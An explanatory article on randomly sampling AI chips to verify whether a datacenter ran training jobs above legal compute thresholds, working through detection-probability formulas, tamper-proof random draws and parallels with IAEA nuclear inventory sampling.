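# Random sampling of AI chips to detect large computing jobs

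## What inspectors want to know about a datacenter, and what sampling can tell them

Random sampling of AI chips is a proposed method for checking whether a datacenter's owner has run an AI computation above an agreed size. An inspector picks a small number of chips at random, examines each one for evidence that it took part in such a computation, and draws a conclusion about all the owner's chips. Auditors similarly check a few invoices to learn about a year of accounts.

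An inspector wants to know whether a datacenter has, in recent months, run a job that the rules forbid or that the owner should have reported. Looking at the racks, cables and cooling pipes doesn't reveal this, because a datacenter looks the same whatever it computes. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

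*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two parts. The first is checking that an owner has described its declared computations accurately. The second is checking that there are no undeclared computations, which requires accounting for the use of every known datacenter and ruling out hidden ones. Sampling mainly helps catch undeclared work on known chips, and is much less useful for detecting hidden datacenters.

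### Accelerators

An accelerator is a datacenter processor specialised for the arithmetic of AI, such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, Google's TPUs and AMD's MI250. Gaming cards such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090 do similar arithmetic but have slower links to other chips. Large training runs depend on fast links, so Shavit leaves gaming cards out of the monitoring scheme.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output, in a long series of small steps. The weights of a large model do not fit in the memory of one chip, so developers split them across multiple chips that compute every step together.

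A large job would need only a modest number of chips for memory, but it needs thousands to finish in a practical amount of time. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. The same work would have taken a single A100 more than 6,000 years. Developers also have a reason not to use far fewer chips for much longer, since the research group Epoch AI expects, for economic reasons, that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of resources. A large job therefore has to run on many chips at once, which gives an inspector who samples chips at random a chance of detecting it.

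### FLOP and chip-days

The unit of size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. To count a job, add up all the operations that went into it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for doing this from the hardware side:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

Here $C$ is the total in FLOP, $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ is the duration in seconds, $H$ is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and $U$ is the average fraction of that peak that the chips achieve.

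Take an H100, which peaks at roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one H100 at full use performs $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP a day. Call that a chip-day. A job of $10^{26}$ FLOP then takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{8.64 \times 10^{19}} \approx 1.16 \text{ million chip-days.}$$

Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. If they reach 40 percent of their peak, the same job takes 2.9 million chip-days. The table applies both assumptions to a 90-day run.

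| Job size (FLOP) | Chip-days at full use | H100s for 90 days, full use | H100s for 90 days, 40% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ | 116,000 | 1,300 | 3,200 |
| $10^{26}$ | 1.16 million | 12,900 | 32,000 |
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 5.8 million | 64,000 | 161,000 |

The last row is about the size of Grok 4, the largest training run publicly known according to Epoch AI.

The conversion between operations and chip-days is approximate, partly because it depends on numerical precision. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100 a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, about double the 16-bit figure. The Commission's guidelines count every operation equally whatever its precision, so an operator who can train in 8-bit needs about half the chip-days to reach the same count.

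The other is repeated work. Chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that its owner declares at $10^{25}$ FLOP although the chips performed $1.5 \times 10^{25}$.

The Commission's guidelines let a developer leave this repeated work out of the count, and they accept estimates within 30 percent. An inspector who estimates from chip time can therefore get a larger number than an honest developer reports.

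### How large is "large"?

Two laws in force in 2026 set training-compute thresholds in FLOP. The European Union's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP, and classes models with such capabilities as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

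Neither threshold comes with a programme of chip inspections. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. California relies on what developers publish and report, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the state's attorney general enforces the civil penalties. However, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether they are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

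A job can exceed a legal compute threshold and still use only a small share of a datacenter's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI datacenter has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s. At full use, that site could finish a $10^{26}$ FLOP job in under two days. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do around 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. One such run, spread over the same period, would occupy about one chip in 70. This participating share matters more to a sampling inspector than the size of the job. As sites grow and the legal threshold stays fixed, the share falls and the inspector has to check more chips.

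### The inspector and the operator

The inspector checks compliance, and the operator is the party whose chips are examined. Technical papers often call them the Verifier and the Prover. Shavit assumes an operator that may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. A high chance of detection can be enough to deter such an operator. An operator that does not mind getting caught is a problem for enforcement that better sampling will not solve.

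In the domestic setting, the inspector is a regulator and the operator is a company under its jurisdiction. The regulator can demand records and impose penalties. In the international setting, the inspector is another government or an international body, and the operator may be a state or a state-backed company. States have accepted intrusive checks before when they gained from them. Under the START treaties, Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in exchange for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

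Politics aside, the international case is harder because a government could make several companies each lend a few chips to one secret job, so that only a tiny share of any company's chips takes part. Shavit proposes treating all the operators as one large operator and sampling from all their chips. That takes many more checks, and Shavit expects it to be feasible only for the largest runs.

### One chip is enough

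Suppose an operator runs a forbidden job on 10,000 accelerators. The operator must hide the evidence on all of them, because the inspector can detect the job by finding evidence on just one. The inspector doesn't need to know where in the building the job ran, since a random sample is equally likely to include any chip. Each additional chip sampled lowers the chance of missing the job, and a short formula gives the number of chips to check for any chance of detection the parties want.

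Sampling is unlikely to detect a small job, such as fine-tuning an existing model on a few dozen accelerators, because so few chips are involved. If a sample turns up nothing, the inspector can't conclude that no job took place, only that they would probably have found a trace of a job of a given size if there had been one.

Even that statement holds only under four conditions.

1. The catalogue is complete. The catalogue is the list of chip identifiers, owners and locations from which the inspector draws the sample. If the operator runs the whole job on chips that are missing from the list, the chance of detection is zero, however many listed chips the inspector checks.
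2. The selection is random and unpredictable. An operator who can guess which chips the inspector will choose can keep the job off them. The same goes for an operator who gets to offer the chips for inspection.
3. A participating chip shows a trace, meaning evidence on or around the chip that it took part in a particular job. If inspectors recognise only half of the participating chips they examine, the sample works as if half as many chips had taken part. The trace also has to separate the forbidden job from permitted ones, since accelerators also run climate models and other scientific work. Otherwise the inspector will raise false alarms.
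4. The operator cannot swap or clean a chip between selection and check. A perfect draw is worthless if the operator has a day to replace the chosen chip with an innocent one or erase what it holds.

A larger sample can't make up for a complete failure of any of these, but it can make up for a partial one, such as a trace that shows on only some chips, if the inspector knows roughly how bad the failure is.

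### What exists in 2026

Existing tools are better at showing where a chip is than what it has computed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews the options open to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that administers export controls on AI chips. It rates on-site inspection as an established practice. Officials visit a datacenter and compare serial numbers with their records. These inspections are meant to catch smuggling, so an inspector can complete one without learning anything about what the chips were doing.

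There is no complete catalogue of AI chips and their locations. The Bureau holds export licence applications and shipping records, but these show cumulative exports, not which chips are in a given building today. A central registry of chips and their owners is still only a proposal, and any future registry would probably be incomplete from the start. In 2023, Shavit counted hundreds of thousands of accelerators already sold, some of which governments might be unable to locate.

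Random selection works with existing technology and requires only a list of chips and a way to choose from it that the operator cannot predict. Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless classify one obvious use of it as novel, in which officials pick serial numbers at random and require the owners to send in those chips at short notice.

The trace is the least developed part. Shavit proposes that accelerators occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, for an inspector to read later. Baker and colleagues describe certain built-in security features as already common, so some of the groundwork is in place. But they expect that operators could get around checks built into chips, or attached to them, until research and infrastructure improve substantially.

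Inspectors can partly guard against swapped chips. Each advanced accelerator carries a unique cryptographic key that lets a working chip prove its identity, which is a much stronger check than a serial-number sticker that a smuggler can forge. The key does not show whether the operator has altered the chip's records, so Shavit relies on physical examination for that. He reasons that most attacks on a chip's protections leave damage that is hard to hide, especially inside tamper-evident packaging, and that inspectors would count a chip with such damage as a detection.

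## A datacenter of 100,000 accelerators: how many chips to check

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether some of the 100,000 H100s in a datacenter ran a forbidden job in the last 90 days. Assume for now that the four conditions for sampling hold perfectly, so every participating chip shows a trace.

The inspector would like to check as few chips as possible because inspections take staff time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI chips, rates physical inspection as deployable today but labour-intensive. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, checking all 100,000 chips would take 100 inspectors a year.

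### The chance of missing every participating chip

Let $N$ be the number of chips in the catalogue, $K$ the number that took part in the job, and $n$ the number the inspector checks. The inspector misses the job only if all $n$ chips come from the $N-K$ that did not take part.

Say that 10,000 of the 100,000 chips took part. The first chip drawn is uninvolved with probability 90,000/100,000. If it is, 99,999 chips remain, of which 89,999 are uninvolved, so the second chip is uninvolved with probability 89,999/99,999. The chance of missing the job is the product of $n$ such fractions:

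$$P(\text{miss}) = \frac{N-K}{N} \cdot \frac{N-K-1}{N-1} \cdots \frac{N-K-n+1}{N-n+1} = \frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The expression on the right is the number of samples that contain no participating chip divided by the number of possible samples. This is the hypergeometric formula, which applies to sampling without replacement.

The fractions hardly change from one draw to the next, because the sample is tiny compared with the datacenter. Treating them all as equal gives a much simpler formula. With $q = K/N$ for the participating share,

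$$P(\text{miss}) \approx (1-q)^n$$

This is the binomial formula, and it would be exact if the inspector put each chip back before drawing the next. For 44 checks and a 10 percent share, the exact chance of a miss is 0.969 percent, and the formula gives 0.970 percent. The formula errs on the safe side, slightly overstating the chance of a miss, because it ignores that each uninvolved chip the inspector sets aside makes the next draw slightly more likely to hit a participating one.

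To find the sample size for a detection probability $p$, require that $(1-q)^n$ is at most $1-p$ and solve for $n$:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

Rounding up to whole chips gives this table.

| Participating share | Participating chips | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 95% | Checks for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
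| 1% | 1,000 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

When the share $q$ is small, 99 percent detection takes about $4.6/q$ checks, so halving the share doubles the number of checks. Going from 90 to 99 percent detection also doubles it, at any share. For example, if 22 checks leave a 10 percent chance of a miss, another 22 reduce that chance to 1 percent.

If the chips run at peak speed for 90 days, a job of $10^{26}$ FLOP occupies about 13 percent of this datacenter, and 34 checks detect it with 99 percent probability. A job of $10^{25}$ FLOP occupies only 1.3 percent, and detecting it with the same probability takes about 350 checks. If the chips reach only 40 percent of their peak speed, the operator has to use two and a half times as many, so the inspector needs only 12 checks for the larger job and 142 for the smaller one. It's still sensible to assume peak speed,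 as Shavit does, because otherwise an operator with unusually efficient code would face a lower chance of detection than the inspector intended.

### Why the size of the datacenter hardly matters

Each draw hits a participating chip with probability $q$, whether the datacenter has ten thousand chips or ten million. The total number affects the exact formula only because the pool shrinks slightly as the inspector removes chips. To have a 99 percent chance of detecting a job that uses 1 percent of the chips, the inspector must check 368 chips in a datacenter of 1,000, 448 in one of 10,000, 458 in one of 100,000, and 459 in one of a million or more.

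The same holds in other fields. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* calculates how many containers of nuclear material the Los Alamos laboratory should measure to be 95 percent sure of finding a defect. The answer is 99 if 3 percent of the containers are defective, 59 if 5 percent are, and 29 if 10 percent are, whether there are 15,000 containers or 10 million. The number is lower for small stocks. With 100 containers and 3 percent defects, the laboratory has to measure 63. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* describes a swine fever survey on an island in Timor-Leste that also arrived at 29 samples, for 5,000 animals and a 10 percent infection rate.

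The choice between the exact and approximate formulas also makes little practical difference. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the International Atomic Energy Agency's approximation gives a sample size at most three items larger than the exact calculation.

An inspector looking for a job that uses a fixed number of chips has to check more chips in a larger datacenter. A job on 1,000 chips uses 1 percent of a datacenter of 100,000 chips but 0.1 percent of a datacenter of a million, so the number of checks needed rises from 459 to about 4,600.

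Even so, the number of checks can stay manageable for very large populations. ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* proposes checking the location of a random sample of all the controlled chips that American companies sell, which total millions a year. It estimates that 5,000 inspections a year would give more than 90 percent confidence that nobody was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer. By the formula above, 5,000 checks have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one smuggled chip if about 460 chips per million are smuggled.

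### Traces that show only some of the time

Now drop the assumption that every participating chip shows a trace. Suppose the inspector recognises a participating chip with probability $r$, the trace rate. A single check then succeeds only if the chip took part and the trace shows, which happens with probability $qr$. The chance of a miss becomes

$$P(\text{miss}) \approx (1-qr)^n$$

With a 10 percent share and a trace rate of one half, $qr$ is 5 percent, and a 99 percent chance of detection takes 90 checks instead of 44. With a trace rate of one tenth, it takes 459 checks.

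Veterinarians use this formula to show that a country's cattle are free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) give it in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, with the infected share in place of $q$ and the test's sensitivity in place of $r$. Veterinarians can measure a test's sensitivity on animals they know to be infected. A chip inspector could similarly run a known job on some chips and count how many show the trace afterwards.

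The formula assumes that the trace fails on one chip independently of the others, or at least that it fails on some of the job's chips and works on the rest. This does not hold if the operator can suppress the trace on every chip at once. Suppose there is an even chance that the operator can do this, and that the trace otherwise works on every chip. The average trace rate is still one half, but the probability of detecting the job is now just under 50 percent, whether the inspector checks 90 chips or 9,000. An inspector who knows only the average rate could badly overestimate the detection probability, so it is important to find out why a trace fails as well as how often.

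### Eight chips in one server

H100s usually sit in servers of eight, and the eight chips in a server usually run the same job, so checking all eight does not give an inspector eight independent draws. Checking every chip in six servers would cover 48 chips, more than the 44 required in the table, but would usually amount to only about six independent draws.

If one chip in an eight-chip server is not involved in the job, the other seven almost certainly aren't either, so checking them adds almost nothing. Checking every chip in six servers therefore amounts to only six independent draws. If a tenth of the datacenter's chips are involved, the chance of missing the job is $0.9^6$, or 53 percent. The table's 44 checks must be independent draws, which in practice means 44 different servers. An inspector who draws chip identifiers at random from the whole catalogue will usually achieve this,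 because the datacenter has 12,500 servers and the chance that any two of the 44 chips share one is only about 6 percent.

The standard statistical correction for this is to multiply the sample size by a "design effect" (Stevenson, 2021, *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*).

$$D = 1 + (b-1)\rho$$

where $b$ is the number of animals that the researcher tests in each herd and $\rho$ measures how alike the animals in a herd are, from 0 (no more alike than animals from different herds) to 1 (identical). For diseases that do not spread between animals, $\rho$ is typically below 0.05. For chips that share a server and a job it is close to 1. With $b = 8$ the design effect is then 8, and the inspector needs $44 \times 8 = 352$ chips, which again comes to 44 servers.

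Checking several chips per server makes sense when the trace is unreliable. Suppose the trace rate is one half and the trace fails independently on each chip. If the inspector checks one chip per server, 90 servers are enough. Checking two chips per server raises the chance of recognising a participating server from 50 to 75 percent and reduces the number of servers to 60. Checking all eight raises the chance to 99.6 percent and brings the number of servers back down to 44, but the inspector must then check 352 chips. Which plan takes the least work depends on whether most of the effort goes into reaching a server or examining a chip.

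*Changes in the risk management of Salmonella enterica subspecies diarizonae* describes a Swedish survey of sheep for salmonella that used these two stages. The researchers planned to test enough animals in each flock to recognise an infected flock 95 percent of the time. They then calculated that they needed 315 flocks to have a 95 percent chance of finding the infection if 1 percent of flocks had it. The formula with $q = 0.01$ and $r = 0.95$ gives 314.

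Chips that are close together can have faster links, so a job on 10,000 chips may fill one of the datacenter's ten halls. An inspector who saves time by picking one hall at random and drawing all 44 chips there has a 10 percent chance of detecting the job. Drawing 44 chips at random from all ten halls raises the chance to 99 percent.

### Repeated rounds

An inspector can also check in several rounds. If each round uses a fresh random sample and the traces of the job are still there, the probabilities of missing the job in each round multiply together. For a job that uses 10 percent of the chips, checking 22 chips a month leaves a 9.8 percent chance of missing it after one month, 0.97 percent after two and 0.1 percent after three. Three rounds give the same result as checking 66 chips at once, but the inspector may find the job while it is still running. A round before the job starts doesn't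 help, and neither does rechecking the same chips if the first check would have found the trace.

Repeating the checks also makes it hard to hide a job by running it on fewer chips for longer. Each sample is less likely to include one of the job's chips, but the inspector gets more rounds of sampling. Suppose the job would take one month on 10 percent of the chips. The inspector's 22 checks detect it with a probability of 90.2 percent. If the operator uses 5 percent of the chips for two months, the inspector gets two rounds, and the probability is 89.5 percent. With 1 percent of the chips for ten months, it is 89.0 percent, so nine extra months reduce the chance of detection by only about one percentage point. Shavit calculated this for a wide range of job sizes and found that detection fell by less than 5 percent even when the operator stretched the run a hundredfold.

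### A draw that neither side can steer

These results hold only if the inspector picks the chips at random. If the inspector checked the same 44 chips every time, the operator could run the job on the other 99,956, and the detection probability would be zero.

Detection falls less if the operator can predict only part of the sample. Suppose the inspector always picks 33 chips at random from the front half of the building and 11 from the back. The operator puts the whole 10,000-chip job in the back half, where it occupies a fifth of the chips. The 33 checks at the front can't find it, and the 11 at the back miss it with probability $0.8^{11}$, or 8.6 percent, so the chance of detection falls from 99 to 91 percent.

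The records should also be fixed before anyone learns which ones will be checked. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model and want to check that it did the work as agreed. The system divides the computation into blocks, and the customer has a random few of them recomputed. If the company falsified 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten, the chance of detection is about 65 percent, by the same hypergeometric formula. The company has to hand over a fingerprint of its records before it learns which blocks the customer will pick, so that it cannot repair them. Jin and colleagues recommend waiting until all the records are in before checking any, because earlier checks may reveal a pattern that lets the company cheat where checks are rare.

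The operator should hand over the numbered catalogue of chips, and fingerprints of any records the inspector will rely on, before anyone draws a number. Otherwise, an operator who learns that the draw has picked position 17 can edit the catalogue to list a harmless chip there.

In an international agreement, each side has reason to distrust a draw that the other controls. If the inspector chose the sample in private, the operator couldn't predict it, but also couldn't tell whether it was random. A hostile inspector might keep picking the machines that hold the most valuable secrets.

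*An authenticated and secure accounting system for international emissions trading* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2020) deals with this problem for power plants and factories, where a foreign verifier and the host country have to agree on which sites the verifier will visit. The simplest method is for each side to name a number and add the two, but a side that hears the other's number first can choose the result. Suppose the inspector names 61,204 first. The operator wants the inspector to check chip 17, so it names 38,813. The sum is 100,017, and because the list has 100,000 chips, the count starts again after the last one and lands on 17.

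The remedy is a commitment, which is the digital equivalent of a locked box. Applied to chips, the procedure of Li and colleagues goes like this:

1. The operator hands over the final numbered list of chips.
2. Each side secretly picks a random number from 1 to 100,000 and sends the other a commitment to it.
3. When both commitments have arrived, each side reveals its number, and the other side checks it against the commitment.
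4. They add the numbers, subtract 100,000 if the sum is larger than that, and select the chip at that position. They strike it off the list and repeat the procedure with the shorter list until the sample is complete.

The commitment to a number $m$ is $c = m \cdot G + r' \cdot H$, where $G$ and $H$ are public points on an elliptic curve (a mathematical object common in cryptography) and $r'$ is a second secret random number. Without $r'$, the other side could try all 100,000 possible values of $m$ and see which one gives $c$. The sender can't later claim to have picked a different number, because finding another pair of $m$ and $r'$ that gives the same $c$ means solving a problem that Li and colleagues expect to take decades of computing.

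Only one side needs to be honest for the sample to be random. Whatever number the operator picks, adding a truly random number to it makes every position on the list equally likely. So an honest inspector knows that the sample is random, and so does an honest operator.

Whoever reveals last already knows the result and may refuse to go on. *PureLottery* (2024), a paper on choosing leaders in computer networks, points out that a participant can influence the outcome by deciding whether to reveal. Suppose the two sides use one joint number to select all 44 chips, and the operator reveals last. A single draw misses a job that uses 10 percent of the chips about 1 percent of the time. If the operator can blame a computer crash and ask for a new draw up to ten times, the chance that at least one of the eleven draws misses the job is about 10 percent.

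Blum (1981) anticipated this problem in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*. Blum imagined a divorced couple in different cities who toss a coin over the phone to decide who gets the car. Both sign their messages, and if one quits because they dislike the result, a judge can force the procedure to finish. An agreement on AI chips would need a similar rule. Shavit suggests treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

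If the inspector and the operator can meet, they can roll dice to select chips at random from a list, much as election officials in Colorado select paper ballots to check after an election. The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* reports that officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting and entered the resulting 20-digit number, the seed, into an open-source program that selects the ballots. The same seed always produces the same selection. In California, the Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* gives the seed and names the program, so observers can reproduce the sample on their own computers. The inspector and the operator could reproduce their sample of chips in the same way.

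Whether the sample is drawn with dice or with commitments, the operator learns it at the same time as the inspectors. Ideally, the inspectors would already be inside the datacenter during the draw, so that the operator has no time to swap a chip.

### What a clean sample means

Suppose the inspector checks 459 chips and finds nothing. This limits how many chips are likely to have taken part. To find the limit, ask which share would have produced a clean sample only 5 percent of the time:

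$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. With 459 clean checks, the inspector can say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 650 of the catalogued chips (0.65 percent) took part. At full use for 90 days, 650 H100s perform about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is half the European threshold. With 44 clean checks, the limit is about 6,600 chips, which is more than enough for a job of $10^{25}$ FLOP. If the trace shows on only half of the participating chips, both limits double. Neither limit covers chips missing from the catalogue.

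The 95 percent means that if the true share is above the limit, a random sample of this size will reveal it at least 95 times in 100. It is not the probability that the operator is innocent. Meletis and colleagues make the same distinction for cattle, between the probability that testing finds the infection if it is present and the probability that the herd is healthy given that testing found nothing. The second probability also depends on how likely the infection was beforehand.

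Take 1,000 operators, and suppose that 50 of them ran a forbidden job on 10 percent of their chips. The inspector had a 5 percent suspicion of each. A sample of 22 chips detects such a job with a probability of about 90 percent, so the inspector catches 45 of the 50 and misses five. The 950 innocent operators all have clean samples too, provided that no check raises a false alarm. There are then 955 operators with clean samples, of whom five are guilty. The suspicion of any one of them has fallen from 5 percent to

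$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.1}{0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.95} \approx 0.5\%$$

If the inspector had initially put the chance of guilt at 50 percent, the same clean sample would lower it to 9 percent. Two governments that trust each other to different degrees can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same inspection is reassuring. They can still agree on the detection probability, which an agreement can specify.

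They would also have to specify the share of chips the job uses. The 22 checks had a 90 percent chance of finding a job on 10,000 chips, but only a 20 percent chance of finding one on 1,000. An inspector who initially saw a 5 percent chance that the smaller job was running should still see a chance of about 4 percent after the clean sample.

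## Nuclear safeguards: how inspectors have sampled declared material

Since the early 1970s, international inspectors have used random samples to check what states say about their uranium and plutonium. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, almost all states without nuclear weapons promised never to make them. They may run reactors and fuel plants, but they must declare how much nuclear material they hold and where it is. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to compare these declarations with the material on site.

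The operator's list of items serves the same purpose as a catalogue of chips. An item may be a can of powder, a cylinder of uranium or a bundle of fuel rods. The inspector looks for falsified items, which hold less than the listed amount because someone has diverted (secretly removed) some of their contents. Finding one falsified item counts as a detection.

### From one bomb's worth of material to a number of checks

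Inspectors first sort the items into strata, which are groups of physically and chemically similar items that hold similar amounts of nuclear material. At an enrichment plant, for example, cylinders of natural, enriched and depleted uranium form three strata.

Inspectors then work out how many items a diverter would have to falsify to get enough material for one bomb, an amount the agency calls a significant quantity. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives this as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If each container holds 2 kg of plutonium, a diverter has to empty four.

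The IAEA (1982) gives the sample size in its *Safeguards Technical Manual*:

$$n = N\left(1 - b^{1/d}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of items in the stratum, $d$ is the number the diverter must falsify, and $b$ is the chance of missing all of them that the inspector will tolerate. A sample of $n$ items misses any given falsified item with probability $1 - n/N$, so it misses all $d$ with a probability of about $(1-n/N)^d$. Setting this equal to $b$ and solving for $n$ gives the formula. This expression and the datacenter formula $(1-q)^n$ approximate the same hypergeometric probability, though the exponent here is the number of items falsified rather than the number checked.

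The manual works through a stratum of 360 containers of mixed uranium and plutonium powder, each with 0.375 kg of plutonium. A significant quantity is the content of 8/0.375 = 21.3 containers. For a 5 percent chance of a miss,

$$n = 360\left(1 - 0.05^{1/21.3}\right) = 47.2$$

which rounds up to 48 checks. The exact calculation gives 45, if the diverter empties 22 whole containers, which is within the three-item margin that Krieger and Burr found. The saving matters mainly where each measurement is expensive.

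The choice of significant quantity matters much more. Baker cites critics who argue that a bomb could take between an eighth and half of the material the agency assumes. If 4 kg of plutonium is enough, the diverter needs only 11 of the 360 containers, and the 48 checks have an 80 percent chance of detecting the theft, instead of more than 95 percent. If 1 kg is enough, the diverter needs only three containers, and the chance of detection falls to 35 percent.

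### Containers that differ in mass

The formula uses the average amount of material for every item in a stratum. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans*, examine the case where the amounts vary and the diverter empties as few items as possible.

Suppose half of the 360 containers hold 0.5 kg of plutonium each and the other half hold 0.25 kg each. The average is still 0.375 kg, so the inspector still checks 48 containers. But a diverter who takes only the fuller containers needs 16 instead of 22, so the detection probability falls from 96 to 90 percent.

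The inspector can fix this without extra checks by splitting the containers into two strata. The formula then gives 31 checks among the 180 fuller containers and 17 among the others. The total is still 48, but the chance of a miss is now at most 5 percent whichever containers the diverter chooses.

### A lot from a few items, or a little from many

A diverter can also take a small part of the contents of many items. This makes it more likely that the sample includes a falsified item, but less likely that the inspector notices anything wrong with it.

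Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification*, analyse this choice for a pond of spent reactor fuel. They take the example from Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*. The pond holds 2,500 fuel assemblies, each with 96 pins and 2 kg of plutonium, so a significant quantity is 384 pins. The inspector has three instruments and uses only one of them on each assembly:

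- 10 checks with a device that notices only a completely empty assembly
- 65 checks with a device that notices when about 30 percent of the pins are gone
- 25 checks with a device that notices a single missing pin

Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Statistical Analysis Of Convergence And Error Propagation In Stochastic Model* that a diverter who takes two pins from each assembly has to open 192 assemblies, while one who takes all 96 pins from each has to open only four. The table gives the detection probability for these and some other choices, using the exact formula.

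| Pins taken per assembly | Assemblies opened | Checks that would notice | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 192 | 25 | 87% |
| 5 | 77 | 25 | 54% |
| 28 | 14 | 25 | 13% |
| 29 | 14 | 90 | 40% |
| 95 | 5 | 90 | 17% |
| 96 | 4 | 100 | 15% |

The diverter's best choice is to take 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, which is just below the middle instrument's detection threshold. Taking one more pin per assembly would triple the risk of detection. Considering only empty assemblies would have put the inspection plan's detection probability at 15 percent, and considering only pairs of pins would have put it at 87 percent. The agency rates an inspection plan by its lowest detection probability because it assumes that the diverter has done the same calculation.

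The diverter could also take different amounts from different assemblies, a case the agency's standard method leaves out. Joyce and colleagues tested one such mixture in a pond of 2,000 assemblies, using an inspection plan with a 50 percent chance of detecting the diverter's best equal split. Taking 4 pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 from each of 10 raised the chance of detection to 91 percent. This mixture was worse for the diverter than the equal split, but one case can't show that all mixtures are.

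### Quick checks on many items, precise ones on few

Inspectors counter both strategies by combining quick checks with precise ones. A quick check can be as simple as tipping a container to feel whether its weight is about right. A precise measurement may involve weighing the container and sending a sample of its contents to a laboratory.

Inspectors need relatively few precise measurements because a diverter who takes only a little from each item has to take from many items. The IAEA manual gives the example of 12,000 items containing 20 kg of uranium each, from which a diverter wants 1,500 kg. A diverter who empties items completely has to empty 75, and the formula gives 470 quick checks. If the quick check detects a loss only when more than 20 percent of an item's content is missing, a diverter who avoids detection by this check can take at most 4 kg per item. That means falsifying 375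 items, so 96 precise measurements are enough. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann extend this method to several levels in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, with a smaller sample for each more sensitive instrument.

Precise measurements can raise false alarms. The agency flags an item if its measurement falls more than three standard deviations below the declared value. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one in 740 correctly declared items will be flagged. A set of 96 measurements then has a 12 percent chance of at least one false alarm, even if the operator has taken nothing. Inspectors therefore investigate a flagged item further (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2019, *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans*) before accusing the operator of anything.

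### A diverter who splits the theft across strata

The discussion so far assumes that the diverter takes all the diverted material from one stratum. A diverter who takes a little from each of several strata is less likely to be caught in any one of them, so the inspector might seem to need larger samples from every stratum.

The manual proves that splitting a theft among strata doesn't change the inspector's chance of missing it entirely, provided that the diverter empties items completely and every check on an empty item succeeds. If $b$ is the chance of missing a theft of the whole goal amount from one stratum, the chance of missing a theft of a fraction $f$ of that amount is $b^f$. The fractions add up to 1, so the chance of missing every theft is still $b$. In the manual's example of a uranium plant with seven strata, the diverter takes 400 kg from the first, 1,000 kg from the second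 and 100 kg from the sixth. The chances of missing these thefts are 45, 14 and 81 percent, and the chance of missing all three is 4.9 percent.

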